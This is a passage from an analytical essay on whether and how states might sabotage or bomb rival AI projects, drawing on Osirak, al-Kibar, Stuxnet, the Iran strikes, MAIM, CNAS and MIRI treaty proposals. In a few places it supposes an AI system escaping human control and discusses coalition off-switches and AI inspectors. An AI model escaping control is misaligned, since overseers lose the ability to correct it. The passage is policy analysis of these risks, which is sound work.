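|---|---|---|
| **Copying the weights** | Espionage, which international law doesn't clearly forbid | Whether the break-in violated sovereignty |
| **Corrupting a training run** | Perhaps unlawful intervention, probably not force | Whether losing data counts as damage |
| **Wrecking chips or cooling by hacking** | Force | Whether it is severe enough to be an armed attack |
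| **Bombing a data centre** | Force, and probably an armed attack | Whether the attacker has a valid defence |

There is serious doubt about whether corrupting a training run counts as a use of force. Australia's official position, reprinted in CCDCOE's collection of government statements, *Use of force*, counts damage to a country's infrastructure or its functioning as relevant. A government that relied heavily on AI might argue that a ruined model met that test even if every chip still worked. But if most lawyers continue to look for physical damage, the sabotage that is hardest to notice will also be treated as the least serious in law.

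### Israel's case for bombing Osirak

Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the Osirak raid at the UN Security Council on 12 June 1981 as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. He said Iraq had declared itself at war with Israel since 1948 and was trying to build a bomb. According to Blum, Iraq had already received 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as reactor fuel and would soon receive another 24, which together would be enough for one weapon. He said Israel had asked Iraq's suppliers to stop helping and they had refused, and that the reactor would start up no later than the beginning of September.

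Blum quoted several legal scholars, including Humphrey Waldock, who had written that the Charter could not require a state to let its assailant strike a first and perhaps fatal blow. This is a strong argument about nuclear weapons, because a small country might not survive long enough to use its right of self-defence. But Waldock was writing about an assailant, and Blum did not claim that Iraq was about to attack. He said Iraq could have had a bomb by the mid-1980s. Israel acted when it did because it feared losing its last chance to bomb the reactor without spreading fallout.

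A state that feared a foreign AI project could easily reason the same way. It might decide that its last chance to act would come just before the owner copied the weights to secret sites or moved the chips underground. That would be a practical reason to attack soon, but it wouldn't make an attack by the other side imminent.

Iraq replied that it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not, and that it accepted international inspections. The head of the IAEA said that inspectors had accounted for all the site's nuclear material in January, and that Israel had in effect attacked the inspection system.

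A week later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for it, according to the UN Security Council voting record. The resolution affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. It also said Iraq was entitled to redress for damage that Israel had acknowledged causing. By declaring the attack, Israel had therefore made it easier for Iraq to claim compensation. But the Council did not impose the sanctions or arms embargo that Iraq had asked for.

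In explaining its vote, the United States said that a country's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify defensive force, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum*. A state that attacked an AI project because of what the finished system might be able to do would be relying on the same argument that the United States rejected.

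The UN Security Council did not condemn Israel's unacknowledged 2007 strike on Syria's al-Kibar reactor, though that was probably partly because Syria itself wanted to hide the reactor.

### The legal claims over Iran

Israel wrote to the UN Security Council on 17 June 2025, four days after it began bombing Iran. Orakhelashvili (2025), in *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran*, calls the letter "rather sparse on legal detail". The United States sent its own letter on 27 June, five days after its strikes, according to Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*. The United States said it had acted in the collective self-defence of Israel.

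Many lawyers rejected these claims. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concluded that the strikes did not qualify as self-defence, though it also considered other ways to justify or excuse force against weapons programmes. Governments were more divided. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to self-defence, while a group of Arab and Muslim states called for a ceasefire, as Outlook India reported. Most officials who commented on the American strikes expressed alarm or urged restraint, and a few praised them, according to Rosman's *World reacts to U.S. strikes on Iran with alarm, caution* (2025).

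A victim of an unlawful attack must also follow the law when it responds. According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Iran had a right to defend itself in 2025, but its counterattacks were unlawful reprisals because they could not be expected to make Iran safer. If so, an open attack on an AI project would not entitle the project's owner to retaliate however it liked.

The next American justification, sent to the Council ten days into the 2026 war, went further. The *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) described the operation as the "latest stage" of an existing armed conflict with Iran. It mentioned Iran's missiles, its nuclear programme and its support for armed groups, and listed hostile acts going back to 1979. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* developed the argument in April. The theory is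 appealing because, if the earlier conflict had never ended, the attackers might not need to show that Iran had attacked again or was about to.

Just Security's analysis of the State Department memorandum finds several problems with this argument. President Trump had declared the 2025 war officially over. The State Department also confused the rules on when a state may start using force with the rules on when the Geneva Conventions apply. Those conventions can apply after the capture of a single soldier, so under the American theory a very small clash could justify a large war much later. The State Department identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the end of the 2025 war and the new strikes, and did not argue that one was imminent. Blum had made a similar argument in 1981, when he told the Council that Iraq was still at war with Israel, and the Council had condemned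 the raid anyway.

Many governments nevertheless accepted the 2026 attack or avoided judging it, as Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with international norms but considered it justified for global security. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, France criticised it, and China and Russia condemned it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

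The Security Council did not condemn the attackers this time. At its meeting on 28 February, Colombia's delegate warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence. On 11 March the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining, for a resolution that demanded an end to Iran's attacks on its neighbours but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Khachatryan blames the American veto for the omission. The same problem would arise if the United States or China attacked the other's AI project, because the attacker could veto any resolution condemning it, whether or not it admitted to the attack.

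The lawyers who surveyed these reactions think many governments may have treated the war as "illegal but legitimate". People described NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo in much the same way. Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and had few allies, so governments were willing to overlook a weak legal case. Some were also reluctant to upset Trump. A state that attacked a commercial data centre in a less isolated country could not count on the same tolerance, even if the data centre posed a greater danger.

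The theory of a continuous conflict also created a problem under American law. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them, and the deadline would have passed long before February if the 2025 war had never stopped. D'Alessandra writes that government lawyers have let presidents use force without Congress when it serves the national interest and falls short of full-scale war. Congress can still vote to end an open campaign, though both chambers had narrowly rejected such resolutions by the end of March 2026. It gets no vote on a covert action, which normally needs only the president's finding and notice to the intelligence committees. Sabotage by hackers might not even start the 60-day clock, because it doesn't require American troops to enter the fighting. Covert action is therefore politically easier for a president,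 since the few legislators who are told about it can't discuss their objections in public.

### How attacks change the rules

Customary international law develops when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires or allows it. A secret operation contributes almost nothing to this process because other governments can't accept or reject conduct they don't know about, and the sponsor never says why it thinks the conduct is lawful. Stuxnet's sponsors didn't announce the operation, so it left open whether states have a right to sabotage illegal nuclear plants. If they had announced it and other governments had approved, they might have helped to establish that right.

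A state's excuse for breaking a rule can support that rule, even if the excuse is false or weak. In the Nicaragua case, the judges said that a state tends to confirm a rule when it defends a breach by appealing to an exception. By this reasoning, Israel's argument over Osirak showed that it accepted the ban on force and thought an exception applied.

The political scientist Michael Poznansky argues that states hide some interventions because they lack a legal justification for them. He studied American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War and found that leaders were more likely to act openly when they could claim self-defence or the approval of an international organisation. Without such a justification, they were more likely to act covertly, because openly breaking the rule against intervention would have made them look hypocritical and damaged their credibility.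 The United States hid its part in the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, for example, but invaded Grenada openly in 1983, citing a request from a group of Caribbean states.

If Poznansky is right, secrecy can preserve a norm even while a state breaks it. A state that intervenes covertly doesn't claim a right to intervene, so other states can't easily cite its example to claim the same right. Obama worried that admitting to Stuxnet would give other states such an example.

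Another possible explanation for the pattern is that leaders choose covert action because it is cheaper and less risky than an invasion, as Lindsey O'Rourke's work on regime change suggests. The two motives are hard to separate, since operations without a good legal excuse are often ones that leaders don't consider worth a war. The open attacks on Osirak and Iran also show that a weak legal case doesn't always lead a government to act in secret.

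Secrecy also protects a norm less well when everybody knows who was responsible. If governments learn of an operation and don't object, others may conclude that they can do the same without serious consequences, and may copy it while it is still unlawful. After several unacknowledged attacks on AI projects, officials might treat sabotage as a normal part of competition, much as they already treat spying. No government would have defended the attacks in public, so governments would not have agreed on which targets were off limits or how much damage was too much.

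An open attack can at least provoke an argument about limits. The attacker has to explain why its target was exceptional, and critics can hold it to that reason next time. But others may use the same reason for worse purposes. In a petition published by Völkerrechtsblog, international law scholars warned that the 2025 strikes on Iran were eroding fundamental rules on force. Khachatryan argues that the law can survive states breaking it, but not states redefining "self-defense" to mean whatever they think their grievances entitle them to do.

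Just Security's survey of reactions to the 2026 war is less pessimistic. It notes that Israel and the United States still tried to justify themselves in legal language, which suggests that they want to change the rules rather than abandon them. But it also warns that an old "right of self-preservation" may be returning, under which states in the 19th century claimed they could do almost anything to survive. Under such a right, a government would largely decide for itself when its survival was at stake.

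If a precedent makes each state slightly more willing to attack, the overall risk of an attack could rise substantially. Suppose ten states could use a new precedent, and it raises each one's chance of attacking a harmless AI project from 1 to 2 per cent a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one such attack rises from about 10 to about 18 per cent a year. An attacker that considers only the project it wants to stop will overlook this added risk.

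### Whether fear of superintelligence could justify an attack

The legal case for attacking an AI project would be weaker than the case for attacking the nuclear programs of Iraq or Iran. Both countries had agreed by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so an attacker could accuse them of violating that treaty. No accepted rule of international law forbids a state to build superintelligence, so training a dangerous model may not violate any other state's legal rights. Without a violation, a rival would have no legal basis for countermeasures.

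The risk of an accident might provide a better excuse than the risk of domination. International law allows a narrow plea of necessity when a state breaks an obligation because it has no other way to prevent a grave and imminent danger. The plea can't excuse aggression, but a government might offer it for a limited cyberattack on an AI system that was already escaping human control. The plea would be much harder to use months earlier, when experts still disagreed about whether the system would escape.

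Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as force itself, so publishing a threat can be a legal problem in itself. In Resolution 487, the Security Council told Israel to refrain from further attacks and from threats of them. If bombing a rival's data centre would be unlawful, officially threatening to bomb it probably is too. MAIM depends on such threats at the top of its escalation ladder. A threat to corrupt training runs might avoid the ban, if corrupting them doesn't count as force, but it could still break the rule against intervention.

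Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object to threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, calling them "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one being unilateral and coercive, while its rivals are trying to maintain a balance of power. They argue that a state could consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war, and that sabotage could be a proportionate response.

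As a moral argument, this has some force. If a rival were about to gain the power to destroy or subjugate other countries, telling them to wait for its first attack would be little help. But the argument doesn't fit current law, under which the test is whether an armed attack has happened or is imminent. It also depends on outsiders being able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial project. If an American company sincerely said that it was building AI to cure diseases, China might still believe that it was trying to dominate the world.

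Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt as officials grasp the danger. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Present opinion may indeed not last, but the nuclear example only partly supports them. Although governments came to accept that a few countries would threaten each other with nuclear retaliation, in 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned an attack meant to stop another country from getting the bomb.

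The reactions to the 2026 war are better evidence for their prediction, since many Western governments tolerated a preventive attack that their own lawyers would have struggled to defend. But those governments were reacting to Iran's conduct over decades as well as to its nuclear programme. That year's attacks on data centres don't provide evidence for the prediction, because Iran and Ukraine justified them as part of wars already under way.

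Norms could also move in the opposite direction. If the United States and China made the promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes and kept them for some years, other states might come to see AI projects as protected.

Governments would have to argue publicly for the change that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but the first damaging step on the MAIM ladder is sabotage that nobody admits. States could announce a rule for others to accept or reject while keeping individual attacks secret. Those states would then have to accept that the rule also applied to them. If a country may disable any project that threatens to give its owner overwhelming power, China could use that rule, which the United States would have helped to write, to justify disabling American data centres.

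## What a single state and a coalition would each choose

A state acting alone would probably try covert sabotage first, because it would need nobody's permission and could give up without embarrassment. A coalition would lean towards declared enforcement, because it would struggle to keep sabotage secret for long and its members would want an agreed rule and evidence they could show their own parliaments. But Israel, acting alone, has openly claimed some of its attacks on nuclear sites, and small groups of states have kept short operations secret.

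### Acting alone

A state that fears a rival's AI project can sabotage it without a coalition, because a president and a few advisers can approve the operation without persuading any ally that the project is dangerous.

If sabotage fails, leaders can drop it and few people will know they tried. Retreating from a public threat is harder. In 2012 President Obama said Syria would cross a red line if it used chemical weapons. Syria used them the next year, and Obama did not strike. Syria agreed to give up its declared stockpile, but Obama's critics still cite the episode as proof of weakness.

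A state acting alone can also steal from its rival. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could use it to stay competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to do the same to China. Theft makes sense for a government that fears domination, because it narrows the rival's lead. It is a poor response to the fear that somebody will lose control of a dangerous system, because it gives the system to a second party, and a coalition formed to prevent such systems could hardly approve of it.

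The disadvantages of acting alone and in secret grow with the size of the operation. Few people can know about it, and each way into the rival's computers may work only once. The length of the delay depends heavily on how fast the rival can replace its chips. To hold up replacements for months, the attacker would need cooperation from the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and it couldn't ask for their help without explaining what it was doing.

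### What tipped Israel's decisions

Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran under three different prime ministers, and claimed two of the attacks but not the third.

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public stance** | Claimed the next day | Silent until 2018 | Claimed at once |
| **Scale** | One raid | One raid | A 12-day campaign |
| **Risk of reprisal** | Low, since Iraq was fighting Iran | High | High, but Israel accepted it |
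| **Domestic politics** | Election three weeks away | Unpopular prime minister | Government had just survived a vote to dissolve parliament |
| **Warning to others** | Explicit | Put off for a decade | Explicit |

The attacks on Iraq and Syria are useful to compare because each required a small group of aircraft to destroy one reactor in a single raid. Israel could have kept quiet about either, so the scale of the attacks doesn't explain why it treated them differently.

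Domestic politics alone can't explain why Begin claimed credit for his raid and Olmert didn't. Begin faced an election in 1981, and his opponent, Shimon Peres, accused him of timing the raid to win votes. But Olmert needed good news even more in 2007, because the 2006 war in Lebanon had ruined his standing with voters, and he still gave up the credit for a successful operation. He evidently cared more about avoiding war with Syria, which had missiles that could reach Israeli cities.

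Silence was also more useful in 2007 because Syria could keep quiet too. Assad had hidden his reactor and could pretend it had never existed. Saddam could not have done the same, because Iraq's reactor was a well-known French project with foreign engineers on the site.

Israel attacked Iran openly in 2025 because it needed to strike on a large scale. Years of unclaimed sabotage had not stopped Iran's enrichment, and no government can bomb another country for 12 days without being recognised. Israel also had less to fear than before, because it had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences in 2024.

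The wish to warn others explains the least, because Israel had that wish all three times. In 2007 it only postponed the warning. When Israel admitted to the Syrian strike in 2018, its intelligence minister, Yisrael Katz, said the operation showed that Israel would never let countries that threatened its existence have nuclear weapons, "Syria then, and Iran today".

Three decisions by one country can't separate these influences cleanly, but they suggest a rough order: a state that needs a large attack has to act openly, and a state that can manage with a small one stays silent if it fears reprisal and the victim can save face. For an American or Chinese government considering an attack on the other's AI project, these considerations conflict because the project may be too big and scattered for a small attack to stop, the data centres are too well known for the victim to deny they exist, and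 the victim has nuclear weapons. Such a government might settle for sabotage it knew was inadequate, and then have to decide whether to go further.

### The CNAS proposal

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, has considered what the United States might do in such a position. He writes, as quoted by Wilkins, that a "laggard state" could use physical infiltration or cyberattack to sabotage the leader's AGI (artificial general intelligence, his term for AI that matches people across most tasks). He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He notes that conventional weapons can destroy data centres, but says bombing would cross a major threshold in American-Chinese relations. A French news report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes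 him as saying that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

The CNAS summary recommends that the American government run an exercise exploring at what point, and by what means, it might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and setting up diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China. Some press coverage went further and gave the impression that Stokes wanted the bombing to start. For example, the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Mad Proposal"), an article on a German technology site (Pryjda, 2026), says the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres.

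Stokes told an online event in September 2026 that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. That work would be useful whether the action was secret or open. The president is the only person who has to be convinced before ordering sabotage, but a president who orders a declared strike has to convince other people too, and may have to reveal how American spies got the information.

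CNAS also gives reasons for holding back. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. It finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's, at least for now. It divides the future into phases, including one in which a single state is "on the cusp of AGI", but warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. In that case, a state that planned to attack at the cusp might not recognise it.

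Pryjda reported that William Hartung, who studies arms issues at the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, called strikes on Chinese data centres reckless because they could start a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese news site Guancha reported that he objected in particular to basing a strike on how China might or might not use the data centres in future. This is a strong objection to a preventive strike in peacetime but a weaker one to a limited cyberattack, which would be less likely to start a war, though it would be just as uncertain how China would use its AI.

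Pryjda wrote that Chinese state media compared armed attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report isn't government policy, but said that discussing strikes so openly was poisonous in itself. The publicity also creates a practical problem for any American saboteur, because Chinese engineers who find an unexplained fault in a training run can now point to a published American proposal for causing one.

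### What coalition members need from one another

Governments that act together have to agree on what they are stopping. One may fear AI that escapes human control, another a Chinese military advantage, and a third may only want to keep a powerful ally happy. A written rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, lets them cooperate without sharing a motive. It also protects them from one another, which matters because most governments with large data centres would not want to join a group that could declare any data centre dangerous.

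Each of them also needs to be able to defend the evidence. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He was wrong, and for years voters held the invasion against the governments that had supported it. An ally asked to help attack an AI project would remember this. Evidence about AI would also be harder to share than photographs of a reactor. The proof might be a stolen log of a training run that only specialists could interpret, and showing it would reveal to the owner where the leak was.

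*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post by MAIM's proponents defending their proposal, suggests one way to reduce this problem. States could use their ability to damage each other's AI projects as leverage to demand transparency. An AI system would then inspect a project's code and report only whether the project complied with the rule. A coalition could act on that answer without seeing trade secrets or revealing its spies. But the members would have to trust the inspecting system, and the project's owner would have to give it the real code. The proponents describe this as technical work still to be done.

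The members then have to agree on how to divide the harm that would follow an attack. Suppose that stopping a project would bring 100 units of harm on whoever attacked it, through reprisals and other effects. The most worried state would gain 60 from stopping it and three others would gain 20 each, so none of them would act alone. Together they would gain 120, which is more than the harm, but the most worried state would take part only if the other three bore at least 40 of it.

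Such a bargain is easier to make openly, because parliaments can vote for money, troops or compensation. A government that joins in secret accepts its share of the danger without asking the people who will bear it. Even in an open coalition, the danger may be divided unfairly, because the state that was attacked chooses where to retaliate. After the American and Israeli attack in 2026, Iran fired at Gulf states that hosted American bases. A coalition's weakest member may therefore face more danger than its strongest, and may want a veto in return.

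### How long a coalition can keep a secret

Large groups are bad at covert action because each additional member makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each government that knows the secret has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* governments leaks within a year is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for two governments and 40 per cent for ten. Over *t* years it is 1 − 0.95ⁿᵗ.

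| Governments that know | One month | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 2% | 23% | 54% |
| 10 | 4% | 40% | 79% |

Ten governments could keep a secret for a month more reliably than one government could keep it for a year. This suggests that even a large coalition could hide the date of an attack until it happened. It would have much more trouble keeping its role secret for years, as deniable sabotage requires.

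The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the leaks would not be independent. A member that came to oppose the operation might expose it deliberately, and once one government had leaked, the others would have less reason to keep the secret. The calculation also leaves out discovery by the victim, which can happen even if no member leaks.

Stuxnet is a fair test of how well a small partnership can keep a secret. Two governments kept their roles largely hidden from 2006, when planning began, until officials talked to reporters in 2012. On the figures above, the chance of a leak in those six years was 46 per cent, so the outcome is unsurprising, but it is not good evidence for the 5 per cent figure. The worm became public in 2010 because it spread too widely, which had nothing to do with the number of partners.

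The partnership may have been larger. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that Dutch intelligence, at the request of the CIA and the Mossad, had recruited an engineer who helped get the worm into Natanz. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2024 that the intelligence services had not informed the country's political leaders. A coalition can keep its secrets longer by telling some members very little. But a government that doesn't know what it is helping with hasn't consented to it, and may still face retaliation.

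### Stopping ships together

The Proliferation Security Initiative is the closest existing model of a coalition that uses coercion against dangerous technology. It grew partly out of a failed attempt to stop a missile shipment in December 2002. Spanish forces, acting on American intelligence, boarded a North Korean freighter, the *So San*, and found Scud missiles hidden under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought the missiles legally, and the United States let the ship go because it found no legal ground for keeping them.

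President Bush announced the initiative the following May with ten other countries, and more than 100 have since endorsed it. It has no treaty, headquarters or budget. In September 2003 its members published a statement of principles, promising to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. They also promised to share intelligence quickly and keep it secret, so although the principles are public, the evidence and many of the operations are not.

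Its best-known success came a month after the statement. American and British intelligence had learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya for A. Q. Khan's network. The German government asked the owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts in early October. The governments involved said nothing in public. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes, and news of the seizure came out at the end of the month.

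Four governments kept this secret for about three months. By the leak calculation, they had only a 5 per cent chance of failing. Secrecy also spared Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, from having to respond to a public humiliation during secret talks. Those talks had begun in March, before anyone stopped the ship, so the seizure can't fully explain Libya's decision, but it may have shown him how much the Americans and British already knew.

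The initiative's share of the credit is also doubtful. American officials often cited the *BBC China* as proof that it worked, but John Wolf, then the State Department's senior non-proliferation official, said the seizure was a separate effort, as *Arms Control Today* reported in 2005. If he was right, the case is better evidence for small, quiet groups than for a large coalition with a public rule.

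The model would work best for AI chips in transit. A group of exporting countries could announce that it would stop shipments to a prohibited project, then quietly intercept them in its own ports. This would not affect chips the project already had. A seizure under German and Italian authority, with the shipowner's cooperation, is also very different from destroying a building in another country. China has never joined the initiative and has questioned its legality, so it would see a chip blockade aimed at it as an American weapon, even if American allies took part.

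### Treaties backed by force

Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes, in *TIME* magazine in March 2023, was part of a proposed treaty. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or their armed forces. Countries would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a prohibited chip cluster, members should be willing to destroy the cluster from the air. He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

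Yudkowsky later stressed that he meant force by states under a known rule, which anyone could avoid by obeying the rule. Secret sabotage would defeat the purpose of making the rule known. His argument depends on his premise that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. People who think that outcome unlikely have little reason to accept the nuclear risk, and a half-convinced member government might refuse to bomb when the time came.

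In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 of the H100 chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

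Its enforcement provisions cover non-members as well as members. Where time allowed, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If credible evidence showed that someone was still trying to build superintelligence, a member could take "protective actions" as a last resort. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and stop when the danger ended. Members could not use it to seize territory or change a government.

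A member that attacked would also have to publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its target and the conditions for stopping, either immediately or as soon as security allowed. The other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate for it. These rules would give the attacker most of the benefits of openness and give the target a clear way to end the attack. Members could use cyber sabotage but could not deny it indefinitely.

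The draft leaves two large gaps. First, although the coalition writes the rule, a single member could judge the evidence and decide to act by itself. The ban on ulterior aims might not restrain a government that had convinced itself of the danger. Second, the promise not to retaliate would bind only members, and the most likely target might well be a non-member. The members also could not legalise an otherwise unlawful attack by agreeing among themselves, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter obligations above those of any other treaty.

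Both proposals work much better if the United States and China belong to the coalition. Together they could probably stop a project in almost any other country by controlling its supply of chips, and few governments would dare to retaliate if they used force. If one of them stays out, the coalition becomes an alliance against a nuclear power. It could justify its actions to the public more easily than a state acting alone, but it would have the same reasons to fear open war and would be just as tempted to use deniable sabotage. If both join and one secretly cheats, the coalition would have to act against one of its own strongest enforcers.

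### A shared off-switch

*Superintelligence Strategy* raises the possibility of a joint off-switch, which would let states halt a project that exceeded an agreed limit without breaking into it or bombing it. The owner would have accepted the mechanism in advance, so using it need not be an attack. MIRI's earlier paper on avoiding extinction goes further and describes a worldwide ability to monitor and halt dangerous AI.

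It is difficult to decide how many states must agree before anyone can press the switch. Suppose three states watch a project. Each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for dangerous if it is harmless, and a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger if it is real. If their errors are independent, the number of states that must agree greatly affects the chance of each kind of mistake.

| States that must agree | Harmless project halted | Dangerous project missed |
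|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 0.01% | 49% |

A two-thirds majority makes far fewer wrongful shutdowns than a single state would. It also misses fewer dangers than the 20 per cent a single state would miss. Coalitions would have the same advantage in a vote on bombing. The advantage is smaller if the states rely on the same intelligence, since they would then make the same mistakes.

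The result also changes if one of the three states owns the project and always votes to continue. The other two must then both see the danger for the vote to stop the project, and the chance of missing it rises from 10 to 36 per cent. If the vote must be unanimous, the owner has a veto. An owner might prefer that rule, but its rivals would gain little from the switch and would keep their plans for sabotage.

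An off switch would not help against hidden chips. The owner could agree to one for its known data centres and train elsewhere, or remove it once its model was so powerful that the owner no longer needed agreements. Rivals could also fear that somebody had hacked the switch and could turn off their hospitals and banks along with their AI research. To be safe, the switch would have to be easy for the coalition to use and almost impossible for anyone else to use or remove.

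### A public rule, enforced quietly

States could announce what they will not allow and then keep each act of enforcement secret. Israel did this in 2007. The Begin doctrine had been public since 1981, so Syria could work out why its reactor had been destroyed, but by staying silent Israel let Assad pretend that nothing had happened. MAIM depends on much the same combination if states publish their escalation ladders and use covert sabotage on the lower rungs.

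Combining a public limit with covert sabotage keeps most of the deterrent value of a red line and some of the restraint that silence makes possible. It suits a coalition because all the members can endorse the rule while only one or two know about the operations. If ten governments signed a public limit on training and only two of them carried out the sabotage, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if all ten took part.

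The eight members that didn't know about the sabotage would be publicly associated with acts they couldn't check. One of the two saboteurs might damage a commercial competitor and use the published rule as cover. Other governments couldn't tell proper enforcement from sabotage for private advantage, and the coalition would get the blame for every unexplained fault in a large data centre. Each member would eventually have to answer for an operation it hadn't approved. The members could reduce this risk by letting a small committee review operations in secret, though this would make leaks slightly more likely.

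The design is also weakest when the target won't help keep the attack secret. Assad helped Israel by hiding the damage. If a government instead announced the sabotage and demanded an explanation, the coalition would have to lie, stay silent or defend the attack after all.

### A private warning before open action

A coalition could instead warn the owner privately and attack openly if the warning failed. This would give the owner's leaders a chance to back down without seeming to give in. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States openly blockaded Cuba. But Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that time was running out, and that American missiles would leave Turkey if the Soviets kept quiet about the deal. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

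The private part of that message contained a promise as well as a threat. A warning to an AI developer's government would be more persuasive if it came with a credible offer, such as equal limits on the coalition's own projects. Having tried a peaceful alternative would also strengthen the coalition's legal and political case, provided the coalition was willing to reveal the warning later.

A warning gives the owner time to copy its checkpoints to secret sites, move chips and strengthen its air defences. Suppose that an attack would delay a project by 60 days without a warning but only 30 days after one, and that inspections would delay it by 180 days if the owner gives in. If the chance of the owner giving in is *w*, a warning leads to an average delay of 180*w* + 30(1 − *w*) days, which is more than 60 if *w* is above 20 per cent. A lower chance might still justify the warning, because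 no attack is needed when the owner gives in.

This design suits a declared strike on a data centre better than a cyberattack, because an owner who has been warned can shut out hackers more easily than bombers. But the most important things at the site may be movable, so even bombs could miss them. Satellite pictures showed a line of lorries outside Fordow a few days before the American attack in June 2025, after Israel had started bombing and Trump had openly discussed joining in. Nobody has publicly established what the lorries carried. An AI project could move its chips the same way and send its model weights over a network.

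A coalition's warning also gives the target time to try to divide the coalition's members. It could offer one of them trade, threaten another and ask a third for more talks. A single state has no partners to split off, though the target could still try to divide its legislature.

### Acknowledging the attack later

The attacker can also stay silent while tempers are high and take responsibility later, as Israel did in 2018. By then the victim's leaders may have lost power or be busy with other problems. The attacker also regains some of what it gave up by keeping the attack secret. Other governments learn what it will not tolerate, its lawyers can make their legal case, and historians get an honest record.

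Waiting eleven years to admit responsibility would be of little use in an AI race. If the attacker wanted to deter the next project, it might have to admit its role within months, while the victim was still angry. It also might not control when its role became known. The United States disclosed Israel's strike after seven months, and leaks by officials revealed who was behind Stuxnet. A coalition of ten would have to assume that one of its members would speak first, and would need an agreed statement ready from the start.

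Delayed admission also invites dishonesty, because a government can claim the operations that went well and hide the rest. Coalition members could guard against this by giving an independent body a sealed account of each operation beforehand, to be opened on a fixed date whatever the result. That would let outsiders judge the failures as well as the successes. But it would also create a complete record of illegal or embarrassing acts, which foreign intelligence services would try to steal.
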